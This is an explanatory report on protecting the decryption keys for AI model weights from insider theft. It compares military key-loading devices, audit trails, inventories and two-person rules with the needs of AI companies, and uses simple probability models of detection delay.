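# Can a Dedicated, Audited Key-Loading Device Protect Model-Weight Decryption Keys from Insiders?

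## What does a decryption key for model weights protect, and from whom?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model. A company that wants to keep its weights private will normally encrypt the stored files. Anyone with both the encrypted files and the decryption key has the model, so the company can concentrate on protecting the key, which is far smaller than the weights. The US military, which has protected encryption keys for much longer than AI companies have, loads them into its radios and other encryption equipment through dedicated hand-held devices. It tracks those devices with logs and inventories, and it doesn't let anyone be alone with the most sensitive keys. An AI company could adopt the same practice, but how much this would help depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The hardest thief to stop is an insider,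 meaning an employee, contractor, vendor or key custodian who misuses access that the job requires.

### Why a copy is valuable

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, attributes the value of a copy to what it saves the thief. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and improvements in method. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Both models are old now, so only the proportion between training and running costs matters here. A thief would also need computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

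Theft also removes the developer's controls. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, points out that nobody monitors the queries of a thief running a private copy, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer built in. How long the copy stays useful depends on the thief's purpose. Newer models will overtake a copy stolen for an economic lead, though Nevo thinks it could still be worth years to a rival. A model that can do one particular terrible thing remains useful to someone who wants to do it, even after better models are released. The owner also cannot get the weights back. RAND counted one past theft, or two on a looser reading, of a model that was among the most capable in existence at the time.

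A decryption key protects only the weight file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three US agencies that six China-based companies had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation requires neither the key nor the file, so the episode is evidence of demand for copies but little evidence of how well anyone guards the originals. The key does not protect research methods either. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

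### From the data key to the root key

Large storage systems encrypt files under a chain of keys, rather than under a single key that a company could lock in a safe. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the steps. The machine that writes the file, here the model weights, generates a data key and encrypts the file with it, preferably using AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. A central key service then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a second key, the key-encryption key. The wrapped data key is stored near the file. To read the file, a machine fetches both, sends the wrapped key to the service, gets back the unwrapped data key and uses it to decrypt the file. The key-encryption key never leaves the service.

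One reason for the chain is that Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, which is enough for two thousand keys but far too little for a large model. Another is that a company can replace the key-encryption key by rewrapping the data key, which is only a few bytes, without re-encrypting the weights. However, a thief who copied the data key before the change can still decrypt every copy of the file encrypted under it.

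The key-encryption key also needs protection. As of April 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes an arrangement in which a master key for each location encrypts the key-encryption keys, a second master key in an internal store encrypts the location's master key, and a root key protects the internal store's master key. The root key gives access to every key below it. No other key protects the root key, so its safety depends on hardware, procedure and people. Customers can also keep their key-encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so the keys need not leave it in readable form.

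At each link of such a chain, it matters whether the key is readable or encrypted. US government practice calls a readable key red and an encrypted key, which is useless without another key, black. The wrapped data key stored beside the weights is black, but becomes red while a machine is using it to decrypt them. These terms come from communications security (COMSEC), the government's term for protecting communications, including the control of keys. COMSEC also uses the term fill device, or key loader, for a dedicated portable device that stores keys and transfers them into encryption equipment. The receiving equipment is called the end cryptographic unit. *End cryptographic unit (ECU)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a device that performs cryptographic functions, is typically part of a larger system that it protects, and is the smallest component that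 a key management system can deal with individually. For model weights, this could be an HSM that unwraps data keys or an encryption unit in front of the storage.

### Thirty-two bytes against a terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 TB. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller than the file it decrypts. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which would halve the file to 500 GB, but the key would still be about 16 billion times smaller.

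The difference in size matters because several defences of model weights rely on the weights being large. RAND suggests, for example, keeping the weights on a server that outputs no more than 400 KB an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave, while a 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second. Someone could also copy the key onto a sticky note, since it is only 64 hexadecimal digits long. Output limits and alarms for unusual traffic can make stealing a huge file slow and conspicuous, but they do almost nothing to protect a key. A company has to control the key by other means, chiefly by restricting where it can exist in red (unencrypted) form and who can get at it there.

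A thief therefore has two ways to steal the model. One is to take both the encrypted file and a key that opens it. Neither is useful without the other, and the thief cannot guess the key because there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible 256-bit keys, too many to try. The other way is to take the decrypted weights from a machine that is using them, which requires no key.

Keys other than the data key can also let a thief decrypt a copied weight file. If the wrapped data key is stored near the weights, as Google recommends, anyone who copies the file can probably copy the wrapped key too, and then needs only the key-encryption key. A key higher in the hierarchy also works if the thief has the wrapped keys in between. Someone whose account is allowed to ask the key service to unwrap a data key can get it in red (unencrypted) form without ever seeing the key-encryption key.

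Encryption in storage does not protect weights while they are in use. Processors ordinarily compute with decrypted weights, so someone might take them from any running copy. RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give their users full access to the weights.

### From whom

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand: amateurs at SL1, professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort at SL2, cybercrime syndicates and insiders at SL3, the standard operations of leading state agencies at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. SL1 requires encryption of at least 128-bit strength. SL2 requires at least 256-bit strength and a key management system that holds all keys. But SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although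 RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level, so a company can meet the SL2 rules on keys and still have little protection from its own key custodians. RAND meant the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, and by 2026 they had become a common scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, and add a parallel series for research methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the top level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the same year, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, the first level whose threat model includes insiders.

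The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Recruiting an insider is easier than it may sound, because the recruiter can hide any work for a foreign state and shape the story to fit the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may hear of a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion and training a candidate long before he or she applies for the job. Contractors add to the number of potential insiders. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access given to a third-party contractor reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows that access can spread beyond the person who received it.

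Nevo uses a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the head of the company is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes the employees act independently. If the same grievance or offer would sway many of them at once, the chance of at least one leak is lower. The calculation is still useful for interpreting RAND's limits for SL3, which allow 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights behind an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. On Nevo's assumptions, the chance of a leak is about one in three for the 20 alone, compared with about 6% for three key custodians.

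This is why confining keys to one device and a few custodians is attractive. But other people also work near the weights, and what they can reach depends on their jobs.

| Role | What the job puts within reach |
|---|---|
| Key custodian | Keys, and the device that carries and loads them |
| Storage administrator | The encrypted weights and their backups, often with the wrapped data key alongside |
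| Cluster administrator | The machines that run the model, and possibly the decrypted weights in their memory |
| Researcher with access to weights | Decrypted weights, through whatever tools the research requires |
| Maintainer or vendor of the loader | The loader's hardware and software, before delivery and during updates or repairs |
| Auditor | The logs and inventories that record how everyone else handles keys |

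In real organisations, these roles can overlap. One engineer in a small team may run both the storage and the key service, which gives that person everything needed to steal the weights and decrypt them. Google Cloud recommends separating the people who administer keys from those who administer data, and advises customers who keep both in one project to remove the all-powerful "owner" role from it. But this separation depends on software settings, which some administrator can usually change back. A physical loader is meant to provide a firmer separation. If keys can enter the system only through one dedicated device that logs every use, which of these six people can still steal the model?

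## How does a fill device confine key entry to one channel?

A loader limits how keys get into encryption equipment only if the equipment accepts keys nowhere else. US military radios and encryptors therefore have a fill port, a connector for loading keys. A key loaded through this port never passes through the ordinary computers that storage and cluster administrators control. The people who can still copy it are mainly those who handle the loader, those who put keys into the loader, and anyone who can alter the equipment at either end. Their opportunity to do so depends on where the key is red (readable) and where it is black (encrypted), which the US Army's public manual describes inconsistently.

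### The fill port

Most American loaders share one type of connector. *FILL devices*, a page from the online Crypto Museum, describes it as a six-pin version of the audio plug on US military radios that carries two standard protocols. The older protocol, DS-102, transfers keys and the tables that radios use to hop between frequencies. The newer one, DS-101, also transfers software updates and cryptographic algorithms. A maintainer who can install software through the fill port may be able to change what the equipment does with its keys, unless the equipment checks where the software came from.

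The port restricts what kind of device can load a key, but not which individual device. According to Crypto Museum's *KYK-13*, the wiring of one early loader consists of two ground lines, a request line, a data line and a clock. Nothing in that wiring distinguishes an authorised loader from another of the same model. Armies have good reason to want interchangeable loaders. SNC (Sierra Nevada), which makes the current standard loader, advertises support for more than 150 types of end unit. An AI company with a few loaders and one type of encryption unit could be much stricter by registering each unit to particular loaders.

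### From paper tape to the Simple Key Loader

| Loader | Keys it holds | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| KOI-18 | None | Reads a key from punched tape as the operator pulls the tape through |
| KYK-13 (1976) | 6 | Stores keys electronically, so the tape can stay behind |
| AN/CYZ-10 (early 1990s) | Up to 1,000 | Encrypts the keys it stores and keeps an audit trail |
| AN/PYQ-10 Simple Key Loader (2005) | Many | Encrypts keys with an embedded card and a removable ignition key |
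| KIK-30 (2009) | 40 | Loads a key at the press of one button |
| KIK-11 Tactical Key Loader (Army special forces, 2021) | 40 tactical, 80 strategic | Starts in seconds and carries only the keys for one patrol |
| NGLD-M (in testing in early 2026) | More than 10,000 | Adds a network connection for receiving keys |

With the KOI-18, the key is a punched paper or plastic tape that anyone holding it can read. The KYK-13, from the National Security Agency (NSA), let a unit leave the tape in a safe and carry the keys in a small battery-powered box. Crypto Museum describes its controls as two rotary switches and a transfer button. The user pencils in what each key is for on six ovals on the side, because the device cannot show it. An empty KYK-13 is unclassified, but a loaded one takes on the classification of its keys, which suggests that the keys inside are readable. One KYK-13 can also plug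 into another and copy its keys across, so a custodian with a spare could duplicate them all, and the device's simple electronics seem to leave no record.

The CYZ-10 dealt with both weaknesses by encrypting stored keys and recording its own use, though it weighed about 1.8 kg. Its successor, the Simple Key Loader (SKL), does the same at about a third of the weight. Crypto Museum's *PYQ-10* explains that an embedded card in the SKL, the KOV-21, encrypts the stored keys with a random key kept in a small plastic token, the crypto ignition key, instead of in the loader. Removing the token makes the stored keys useless. Each token works with the loader it has been paired with, so a thief can't simply bring another. The user also has to enter a username and password every time the loader starts, and its USB connection stays off until the login succeeds.

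A guarded button on the SKL zeroizes it, erasing the stored keys even when the loader is off. This helps when an unauthorized person is about to get the loader, but it doesn't erase keys that someone has already copied elsewhere.

All these protections work well against a stranger who finds or steals the loader, but much less well against a custodian who has the loader, the token and the password, since unlocking the loader is part of the custodian's job. The token fits behind a lid in the loader's housing, and if a user leaves it there, only the password protects the keys. The U.S. Army's public manual *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) advises staff to remove ignition keys before they transport cryptographic equipment.

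### Why the KYK-13 stayed in use after its replacements arrived

The KYK-13 had at least four successors by the end of 2009. That November, Route Fifty's *DOD modernizes cryptographic device* called it obsolete but still in wide use, and Crypto Museum reports that people were still using it in 2024, 48 years after its introduction. One argument against it was its key length, which Route Fifty says was limited to 90 bits. Crypto Museum thinks that figure cannot be right, because the KYK-13 loaded secure telephones whose 128-bit keys consist of 120 bits of key and an 8-bit checksum. Either way, a 256-bit key of the sort that protects model weights would not fit in one of its slots.

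Crypto Museum attributes the KYK-13's popularity to its small size, low weight and ease of use. It weighs 338 g, about half as much as an SKL. Crypto Museum complains that the SKL "takes forever to startup" and calls its interface "a nightmare to operate". Demand for the KYK-13 always exceeded supply, and the German firm ANT and the Dutch firm Philips Usfa made their own versions with 32 and 40 slots.

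That is one museum's opinion, but at least one user had a similar complaint. In the U.S. Army's *Special Forces get a small yet powerful cyber support device* (2021), Staff Sergeant Travis Weber, who managed keys for a special forces group, said the Tactical Key Loader started in seconds, while the SKL took minutes. Buyers also seem to have noticed the difference in usability. The US Air Force chose the KIK-30 as the only KYK-13 replacement it would buy and support, and Airforce Technology says the KIK-30 needs no formal training and loads a key with one button. Usability probably doesn't explain everything, since the KYK-13 also plugged directly into most of the equipment units already owned.

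The easy device was also the less secure one, with no login or ignition key. If a well-protected loader is slow and confusing, people will keep using the old one for as long as the equipment accepts it. The organisation may then believe it has one controlled channel for keys when it has two. A delay of several minutes matters more to soldiers on patrol than to data-centre staff who load a key a few times a year. But staff who use a confusing menu so rarely will forget how it works, and may be tempted to keep a simpler method in reserve. An AI company starting afresh can at least choose encryption units that accept only the well-protected loader.

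Another advantage of the small loader, Weber said, is that soldiers take only the keys they need instead of the whole database. The Army's next standard loader, the Next Generation Load Device-Medium (NGLD-M), by contrast, holds more than 10,000 keys. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that it keeps the functions of the older loaders and adds network connectivity. The maker's data sheet, SNC's *Next Generation Load Device* (2024), lists gigabit Ethernet and USB-C alongside the standard fill port. A second manufacturer, General Dynamics (2022), put the Army's planned purchase at 265,000 units over ten years.

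That purchase is running late. Janes (2021) reported that the Army expected full-rate production by fiscal year 2025. HigherGov's *Next Generation Load Device*, a summary of Army budget papers, records a delay in June 2024, partly because the NSA required changes to the hardware's security. *'America’s Pacific Division' leads way in communications security modernization* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the Army held a user assessment of the device on 26 February 2026. SNC still makes an updated SKL with a faster processor and has delivered more than 400,000 key loaders since 2005.

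### One key from order to end unit

Suppose an Army division needs a new key to encrypt traffic on a radio network, as a data key encrypts model weights. The U.S. Army manual describes how such a key moves through the Key Management Infrastructure, an NSA-led system that produces and distributes keys for the U.S. military and its partners.

A controlling authority, the official responsible for the network's keys, decides how many keys to issue and sets the cryptoperiod, the time for which each key is valid. The account manager, the military counterpart of a company's key custodian, then orders the key from an online storefront run by the NSA. Either an NSA facility or the Army's own central offices may generate it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to ensure secure Army communications* (Downer and Rosario, 2026) describes the directorate that operates the Army's top-tier system for generating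 keys and sending them to account workstations. A commander can also direct the account manager to generate a key locally. A local key travels a shorter distance, but the same person then makes it and looks after it.

A central facility sends a key to the account electronically in encrypted form. According to the U.S. Army manual, when one account transfers a key to another, the sender encrypts it with the receiving account's public key, and only that account's private key can decrypt it.

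The receiving workstation is a personal computer attached to a separate device, the advanced key processor. The computer handles orders and records, while the key processor does all the cryptographic work. It generates local keys, encrypts the keys that the account stores and controls access to them. It has its own ignition key and erases itself if someone removes its cover. Some workstations have no key processor, so they can order keys and download them in encrypted form but cannot decrypt or generate any. A person who administers only such a computer therefore never handles a red key. The same division would suit an AI company, with an HSM in place of the key processor.

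To move the key into an SKL, the key processor encrypts it under a transfer key-encryption key that the loader already holds. Each transfer key belongs to one account and usually lasts a year in a small network and three months in a large one.

The first transfer key cannot be encrypted under another transfer key, so a person has to load it. Under the manual, the account manager, an alternate manager or another authorised person does this. Later transfer keys can be sent to remote loaders electronically, provided the site has at least two loaders whose transfer keys expire on different dates. This gives the account manager a great deal of power, because someone who can supply one loader with both the transfer key and the encrypted key can presumably do the same for a second loader.

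Finally, a user connects the SKL to the end unit. The SKL decrypts the key with the transfer key and sends it through the fill port. The key is red (unencrypted) on that cable unless the end unit has its own key-encryption key. Staff must destroy any red copies within 12 hours after a newer key replaces this one.

### Does the key leave the account red or black?

A note to paragraph 3-12 of the U.S. Army manual requires keys to leave the advanced key processor in black form and authorises red output only for a "mission-critical requirement". Yet paragraph 2-6, on ordinary radio network planning, has the account manager generate "the red key" and load it into users' fill devices, without mentioning any mission-critical need.

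Paragraph 2-6 may use "red key" loosely, for a key that the key processor encrypts on its way out. Alternatively, commanders may interpret the exception broadly, since most radio networks are critical to some mission, or the paragraph may describe an old habit that persists despite the rule. Other passages make the loose-wording explanation less convincing. One is a warning to operators not to attach USB devices to an SKL during a red transfer through the fill port, and another mentions both encrypted and unencrypted distribution through the key processor's own ports. The Army seems to expect red transfers to happen, though the manual gives no figures on how often they do. Where the manual conflicts with the Army's policy regulations, the regulations take precedence.

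If the key processor releases only black keys, an account manager who wants to steal a key needs a loader with the right transfer key, and an SKL requires a login and keeps an audit trail. The theft is still possible, but it requires a device that other people can count and inspect. If the key processor releases a red key, the manager can use any equipment that records what passes over the cable, so there may be no missing loader or unusual log entry on a loader to reveal the theft. The key processor also keeps a record, but an entry for an unnecessary red transfer may look the same as an entry for a necessary one.

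Red output also exposes keys to people who have no authority over them. A maintainer or vendor who has tampered with a cable or adapter would get the key itself from a red transfer, but only an encrypted key from a black one.

If an AI company's equipment can release a red key on request, the company depends on people to request one only when they should. The custodian is the person best placed to invent an emergency to justify a request. The company can avoid this dependence by choosing hardware with no red output, but it then has no quick workaround if a loader fails.

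### Keeping the key black until it is inside the end unit

With benign fill, the key stays encrypted until it is inside the end unit. The loader cannot decrypt the key it carries, so neither the loader's user nor someone who taps the cable learns it. The SKL supports benign fill, but the end unit must also support it and have its own key-encryption key to decrypt the key it receives.

That key-encryption key must also be loaded into the unit. In one method described in the U.S. Army manual, the account's workstation generates a key-encryption key for the end units, and an SKL delivers it to each of them in red form. The units can then decrypt any key that the account encrypts under it. One red delivery thus replaces many, and the company or army can supervise that delivery most strictly.

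The benefit shrinks if the same person carries both keys. For equipment that identifies aircraft as friend or foe, the manual allows one SKL to distribute both the red key-encryption key and the keys encrypted under it. Anyone who can unlock that loader may have everything they need to recover the operational keys, much like an engineer who runs both the storage and the key service. The manual also permits operators to deliver the key-encryption key separately, and a company worried about insiders would want to require that.

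In the Army's preferred method, an operator loads a seed key, which the end unit uses to contact the central facility and obtain its operational key. No one carries the operational key by hand, and a copy of the seed key is not a copy of the key that protects the traffic.

The Army requires no additional accounting for a key once it is inside equipment that cannot release it in readable form. This is reasonable as long as the equipment cannot release the key, which depends on the people who design, build and repair it. If one of them added a hidden way to export keys, it would expose keys that nobody was still tracking.

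### Keys over the network

Military radios have long been able to receive new keys over the links they already secure, but they first need a key-encryption key, which has often come from a fill device. So even before the latest changes, the fill port was often the only channel for a radio's first key, but later keys could bypass it.

Over-the-network keying removes the hand-carried step. Bailey (2025), in *Special delivery no longer needed for COMSEC keys*, reports that US Southern Command was the first major command the Army supplied with encryptors that can receive keys directly from the NSA's storefront. Staff registered the encryptors and set them up with the storefront before shipping them to remote sites in Latin America. Authorised recipients there need no loader and can retrieve only the keys meant for their own account and device.

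The Army uses a program called iApp to supply keys to places with poor connections. A manager puts the necessary keys on a server in advance, and staff elsewhere request them over a military network. Bailey (2024), in *The keys to protecting the Army’s firepower*, reports that staff in Okinawa used it in August 2023 to send keys to a signal battalion in mainland Japan after a typhoon interrupted the usual supply. The 25th Infantry Division adopted it for exercises in the Philippines, where, according to Bailey, people bringing keys on hand-held devices could previously take up to a week to arrive.

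The Army's reasons for these changes are mostly speed, cost and the safety of couriers. According to Bailey, direct delivery "eliminates the risk of key exposure while in the field". It does remove the courier as a possible thief, but it gives other people more influence over where keys go. Someone who could register an unauthorised encryptor might have keys routinely delivered to it. The administrators of an iApp server manage keys for many users, although encrypted copies of those keys would be useless without the transfer key.

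An AI company may have much less to gain from network delivery. One Army official told Bailey that carrying a loader to the encryption device could be "as easy as walking across the hall", and in a data centre it usually would be. Network delivery could also let someone with the right account attempt a theft from any connected machine, whereas a hand-carried loader requires the thief to be in a particular room with a particular device, where colleagues may notice. A company that bought a loader like the NGLD-M for physical separation would therefore need to disable its Ethernet port.

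## What do logs, inventories and two-person rules add?

Encryption inside a loader can't stop a custodian who is allowed to unlock it, so the US military also relies on logs, inventories and two-person rules. Logs and inventories reveal a theft only after it happens, while a second person in the room may prevent it. Late detection is less useful to an AI company than to an army, because an army that learns of a stolen radio key can change it to protect future messages, but a company can't recall a stolen copy of its model.

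### From pencil marks to audit trails

The KYK-13 seems to keep no log of its own, so people have to write down what is in it. Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015), a guide for officers who oversee a unit's keys, includes a check that staff have labelled every loaded KYK-13 with the identity of its keys. The label helps an honest user pick the right key, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has copied the keys into a second KYK-13, because it stays accurate either way.

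Newer loaders keep an audit trail, a record of who did what with which key, and when. According to the U.S. Army manual, the loaders now in service record all key actions and transactions, and the account's workstation can upload these records. The advanced key processor, which generates and encrypts the account's keys, keeps a separate trail of its own activity and passes it to the workstation. A transfer from the key processor to a loader should therefore appear in both trails. Tampering with only one creates a mismatch, but this helps only if another person compares the two.

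The Navy handbook sets out who looks at each record:

| Record | Who handles it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Loader's audit trail | A supervisory user or the account manager reviews it | At least monthly |
| Audit data from the key processor's workstation | The platform security officer archives it and sends a copy to a central archive | Within 30 days of archiving |
| Key processor's diagnostic log | The platform security officer reviews it for anomalies | At least every six months |
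| Audit trails of the tokens that identify users to the system | The token security officer reviews them | Monthly |

Reviewers of a loader's audit trail must also record each review in a log and keep that log for two years. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010) requires a new account manager who finds the review log missing to report a security incident. A manager who skips the reviews therefore can't just leave a successor to start a new log.

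It also matters who can clear an audit trail. The Army's manual gives no rule on this, but the 2010 Navy policy describes two kinds of ignition key for the older CYZ-10 loader. An ordinary key let its holder store and distribute keys, while a supervisory key gave access to every function, including setup. A supervisory user was therefore probably best able to clear the loader's trail, and was also one of the people who could review it. The key processor's records are safer because once the security officer has sent a copy to the NSA-managed central archive, nobody in the unit should be able to remove that copy.

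### Who checks the account manager?

The account manager orders, receives, issues and counts keys, and keeps the receipts. The platform security officer is the main independent check inside the unit, and controls the workstation's basic settings and archives its audit data. The U.S. Army forbids this officer to hold any other role in the key management system.

The Army is much less strict about other managers, who may hold several roles at once. The account manager may also be the platform administrator, who runs the workstation's computer. The Navy has the same arrangement. One person can therefore control both the keys and the computer that tracks them, and someone else is required only for archiving the audit data. This separation doesn't extend to the loaders, whose audit trails the account manager may review alone.

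The security officer's independence limits his or her expertise. The Army expects the job to involve little contact with the account and doesn't require the course that account managers take. The Navy handbook recommends giving the role to the unit's existing information security officer, to save staff. This officer can check that the records are complete, but may not know whether an entry, such as a red (unencrypted) transfer, was necessary. The people who could tell are mostly current or former account managers. An AI company with several sites could have the custodians at one site review the logs of another, which would provide expertise without letting anyone review his or her own work.

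### Counting keys and devices

Every item in the military system has an accounting legend code, which determines how strictly the account manager must account for it. The central office of record, which oversees the accounts, tracks code 1 items, including the key processor, by serial number and code 2 items by quantity. Code 6 covers electronic keys that the account reports to the central office. The manager inventories items under these three codes every six months and reconciles the result with the central record. Only the account tracks items under codes 4 and 7, which the manager counts once a year and whenever a new manager takes over.

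Code 7 matters most to an AI company because it covers electronic keys that the account's own workstation generates. The workstation could also generate keys under code 6, but the Army tells its units not to, so the central office doesn't track the keys a unit makes for itself. The person who generates such a key is also responsible for counting it, and counts it less often than a key from outside. A company that generates its own data keys would be in the same position unless it registered each one with someone other than the custodian.

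The Navy adds some protection by having two people conduct each inventory, either the manager and an alternate or one of them and a cleared witness. However, distant units count their own holdings because the manager can't easily visit them. Posts with staff on duty around the clock count their material at every change of watch. Commanding officers must also do a spot check each quarter, though they may delegate two of the four. One suggested check is to pick ten items at random and ask the manager to produce each item or its receipt.

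Navy accounts also compare their records with the central office's every month. The Naval Communications Security Material System likens an inventory to a chequebook that needs frequent balancing. The monthly comparison can find an unrecorded transfer or a missing receipt, but it only compares two databases and doesn't check what is in the safe.

Outside auditors come every 24 months. The Army normally gets the commander's approval and announces an audit about 45 days ahead, although it can send auditors unannounced if it has security concerns. *The Army's Communications Security audit and inspection program* (Hernandez, 2025) describes a team of nine civilians who travel the world and count every key and piece of equipment in each account. Notice means that the right people will be present and the auditors won't arrive to find the unit abroad. But it also gives the unit time to tidy its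 paperwork, and gives anyone who has taken a device about 45 days to return it.

Hernandez lists the most common failings that auditors find, including inaccurate records of destroyed material, missing or badly documented inventories, failures to account for material, and poor control over who enters the facility. Most of this is probably carelessness, but carelessness makes theft harder to detect. Suppose innocent mistakes cause a discrepancy in one account in ten at each inventory, and a theft has occurred in one account in 10,000. Even if the theft always caused a discrepancy, only about one discrepancy in a thousand would come from a theft, so an investigator would quickly learn to expect a clerical error.

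### Two people and two combinations

Two-person integrity requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles certain keys, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The U.S. Army requires it for top secret keys, along with "no-lone zones", rooms where two or more cleared people must stay in sight of each other. Two people from the receiving unit sign for a top secret key. Destroying any accountable material also takes two people, an official and a witness, who must both stay until the destruction is complete.

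Locks enforce part of the rule. Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), a safe for such keys has two combinations, and no one may know or change both. If one person does learn both, staff must change them, count the contents of the safe and report an incident. This divides access to a key between people, whereas split knowledge divides the key itself. The Navy also keeps the combinations in sealed envelopes for emergencies and relies on monthly inspections to detect tampering.

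Once the safe is open, the rule works only if the second person pays attention and understands what they are watching. The Army's staffing rules are hard to reconcile with its definition of the rule. A top secret account needs a primary manager and three alternates, but if a unit lacks enough trained people, two of the alternates can serve only as second persons without completing the training. They probably would not notice every wrong step. They may not have login accounts on the system, so its log presumably records only the person who logged in. The second person may also be junior to the manager and reluctant to object.

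The Navy's 2017 policy makes several exceptions to the two-person rule. One person may generate a top secret key, but it takes two to output the key in red (unencrypted) form. A loader containing such keys doesn't need two-person storage if staff remove its ignition key and lock that key up separately. The ignition keys for the key processor are exempt too, partly because the software records everything their holders do. Here the Navy accepts a log in place of a second person, even though the log would reveal misuse only later. Army commanders can also relax the rule in combat zones and other tactical situations.

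The staffing cost comes mainly from absences. Suppose each person is at work on 90% of days, independently of the others. If one person knows each of the safe's two combinations, both are present on 81% of days, so the safe stays shut on about one day in five. If two people know each combination, the safe can be opened on 98% of days. This is probably why top secret accounts need four people. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would cost far more, because 2 × 168 hours a week is more than eight full-time jobs before leave and sickness. An AI company that loads a key a few times a year could avoid this expense by scheduling each load for a day when two trained people are available.

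A two-person rule can greatly reduce the risk of key theft. If a company is 98% confident in each of four custodians, Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that at least one of them would steal a key is about 8%. If two of them know one combination and two know the other, a theft needs a dishonest person from each pair. The chance that a given pair contains one is 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or about 4%, and the chance that both pairs do is about 0.16%, roughly fifty times lower than 8%. This again assumes that the custodians act independently. The risk is higher if two close colleagues share a grievance or one dishonest custodian recruits another. The rule also doesn't prevent thefts that one person can carry out alone, such as copying a key from an exempt loader.

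### How long before anyone notices?

Suppose a unit checks its keys every *T* months, a theft is equally likely at any time, and each check catches an earlier theft with probability *p*. On average, the next check comes *T*/2 months after the theft. An average of 1/*p* − 1 checks will miss it before one succeeds, and each miss adds another *T* months. The mean delay is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

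The table applies this to the intervals above. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Check | Interval (months) | Mean delay if *p* = 1 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of loader's audit trail | 1 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Six-monthly inventory | 6 | 3 months | 9 months | 57 months |
| Annual inventory | 12 | 6 months | 18 months | 114 months |
| Outside audit | 24 | 12 months | 36 months | 228 months |

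A monthly review by someone who overlooks nine thefts in ten takes slightly longer to detect a theft than a six-monthly inventory that misses half of them. Frequent reviews help little if the reviewer just signs the form. The Navy requires staff to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but this deadline makes little difference if discovery takes months.

Real delays could be longer because an insider who knows the schedule can steal a key just after a check. This raises the mean delay to *T*/*p*, which for a perfect six-monthly inventory is 6 months instead of 3. Holding equally frequent checks on random dates wouldn't shorten this mean delay, but the thief could no longer count on having months before the next check.

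The formula also assumes that every check has an independent chance of catching the theft, which is often wrong for keys. If *p* is 0.5 because half of all thefts leave no trace, a six-monthly check will catch half of them, after three months on average, and never catch the rest. Evidence can also disappear. The Naval Communications Security Material System only requires units to keep records of the keys they generate for distribution by radio until 60 days after the last entry. A unit that keeps them no longer than that will have little to show an auditor who comes every two years.

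Discovering a stolen key after three months may still be soon enough to protect the model weights if the thief does not yet have the encrypted file. Copying a terabyte would take 104 days even at a thousand times RAND's output limit of 400 KB an hour. If the company discovers the theft before then, it can re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and leave the thief with only part of the model. But a storage administrator may already have a complete encrypted backup, and could use a stolen key to decrypt the weights long before the next inventory.

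### What a log can and cannot show

Logs are best at revealing events that don't fit the expected pattern, such as a transfer to an unfamiliar loader, a key issued on a day with no planned load, or a gap in the record. If someone takes a loader, an ignition key or a punched tape, the next inventory will show that it is missing, provided the count is done honestly.

An inventory won't reveal that someone copied an electronic key, because the original is still there and the count is correct. The log may not reveal misuse either. A custodian can transfer a key for a legitimate reason and misuse it a week later, and the entry will look the same as one for an honest transfer. The loader also doesn't record when somebody sees a red key or captures one from a cable. The Army requires no further accounting for an encrypted key package after the recipient decrypts it, although copies remain in the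 recipient's e-mail unless somebody destroys them.

An extra key transfer would be easier to notice at an AI company than in an Army account, which may issue many keys to many units. A company that loads its keys four times a year can match each log entry to a request that someone else approved in advance, and a fifth entry would be obvious. Like equipment with no red output, this matching would raise *p* without requiring more frequent checks.

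### Does logging deter insiders?

The argument for deterrence is that people are less likely to steal a key if they expect to be caught. The U.S. Navy warns key custodians that breaking its rules could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws, and its commanders must set up procedures for noticing changes in the lifestyle or finances of anyone with access to keys. The Army can select people with access to classified cryptographic material for random polygraph tests.

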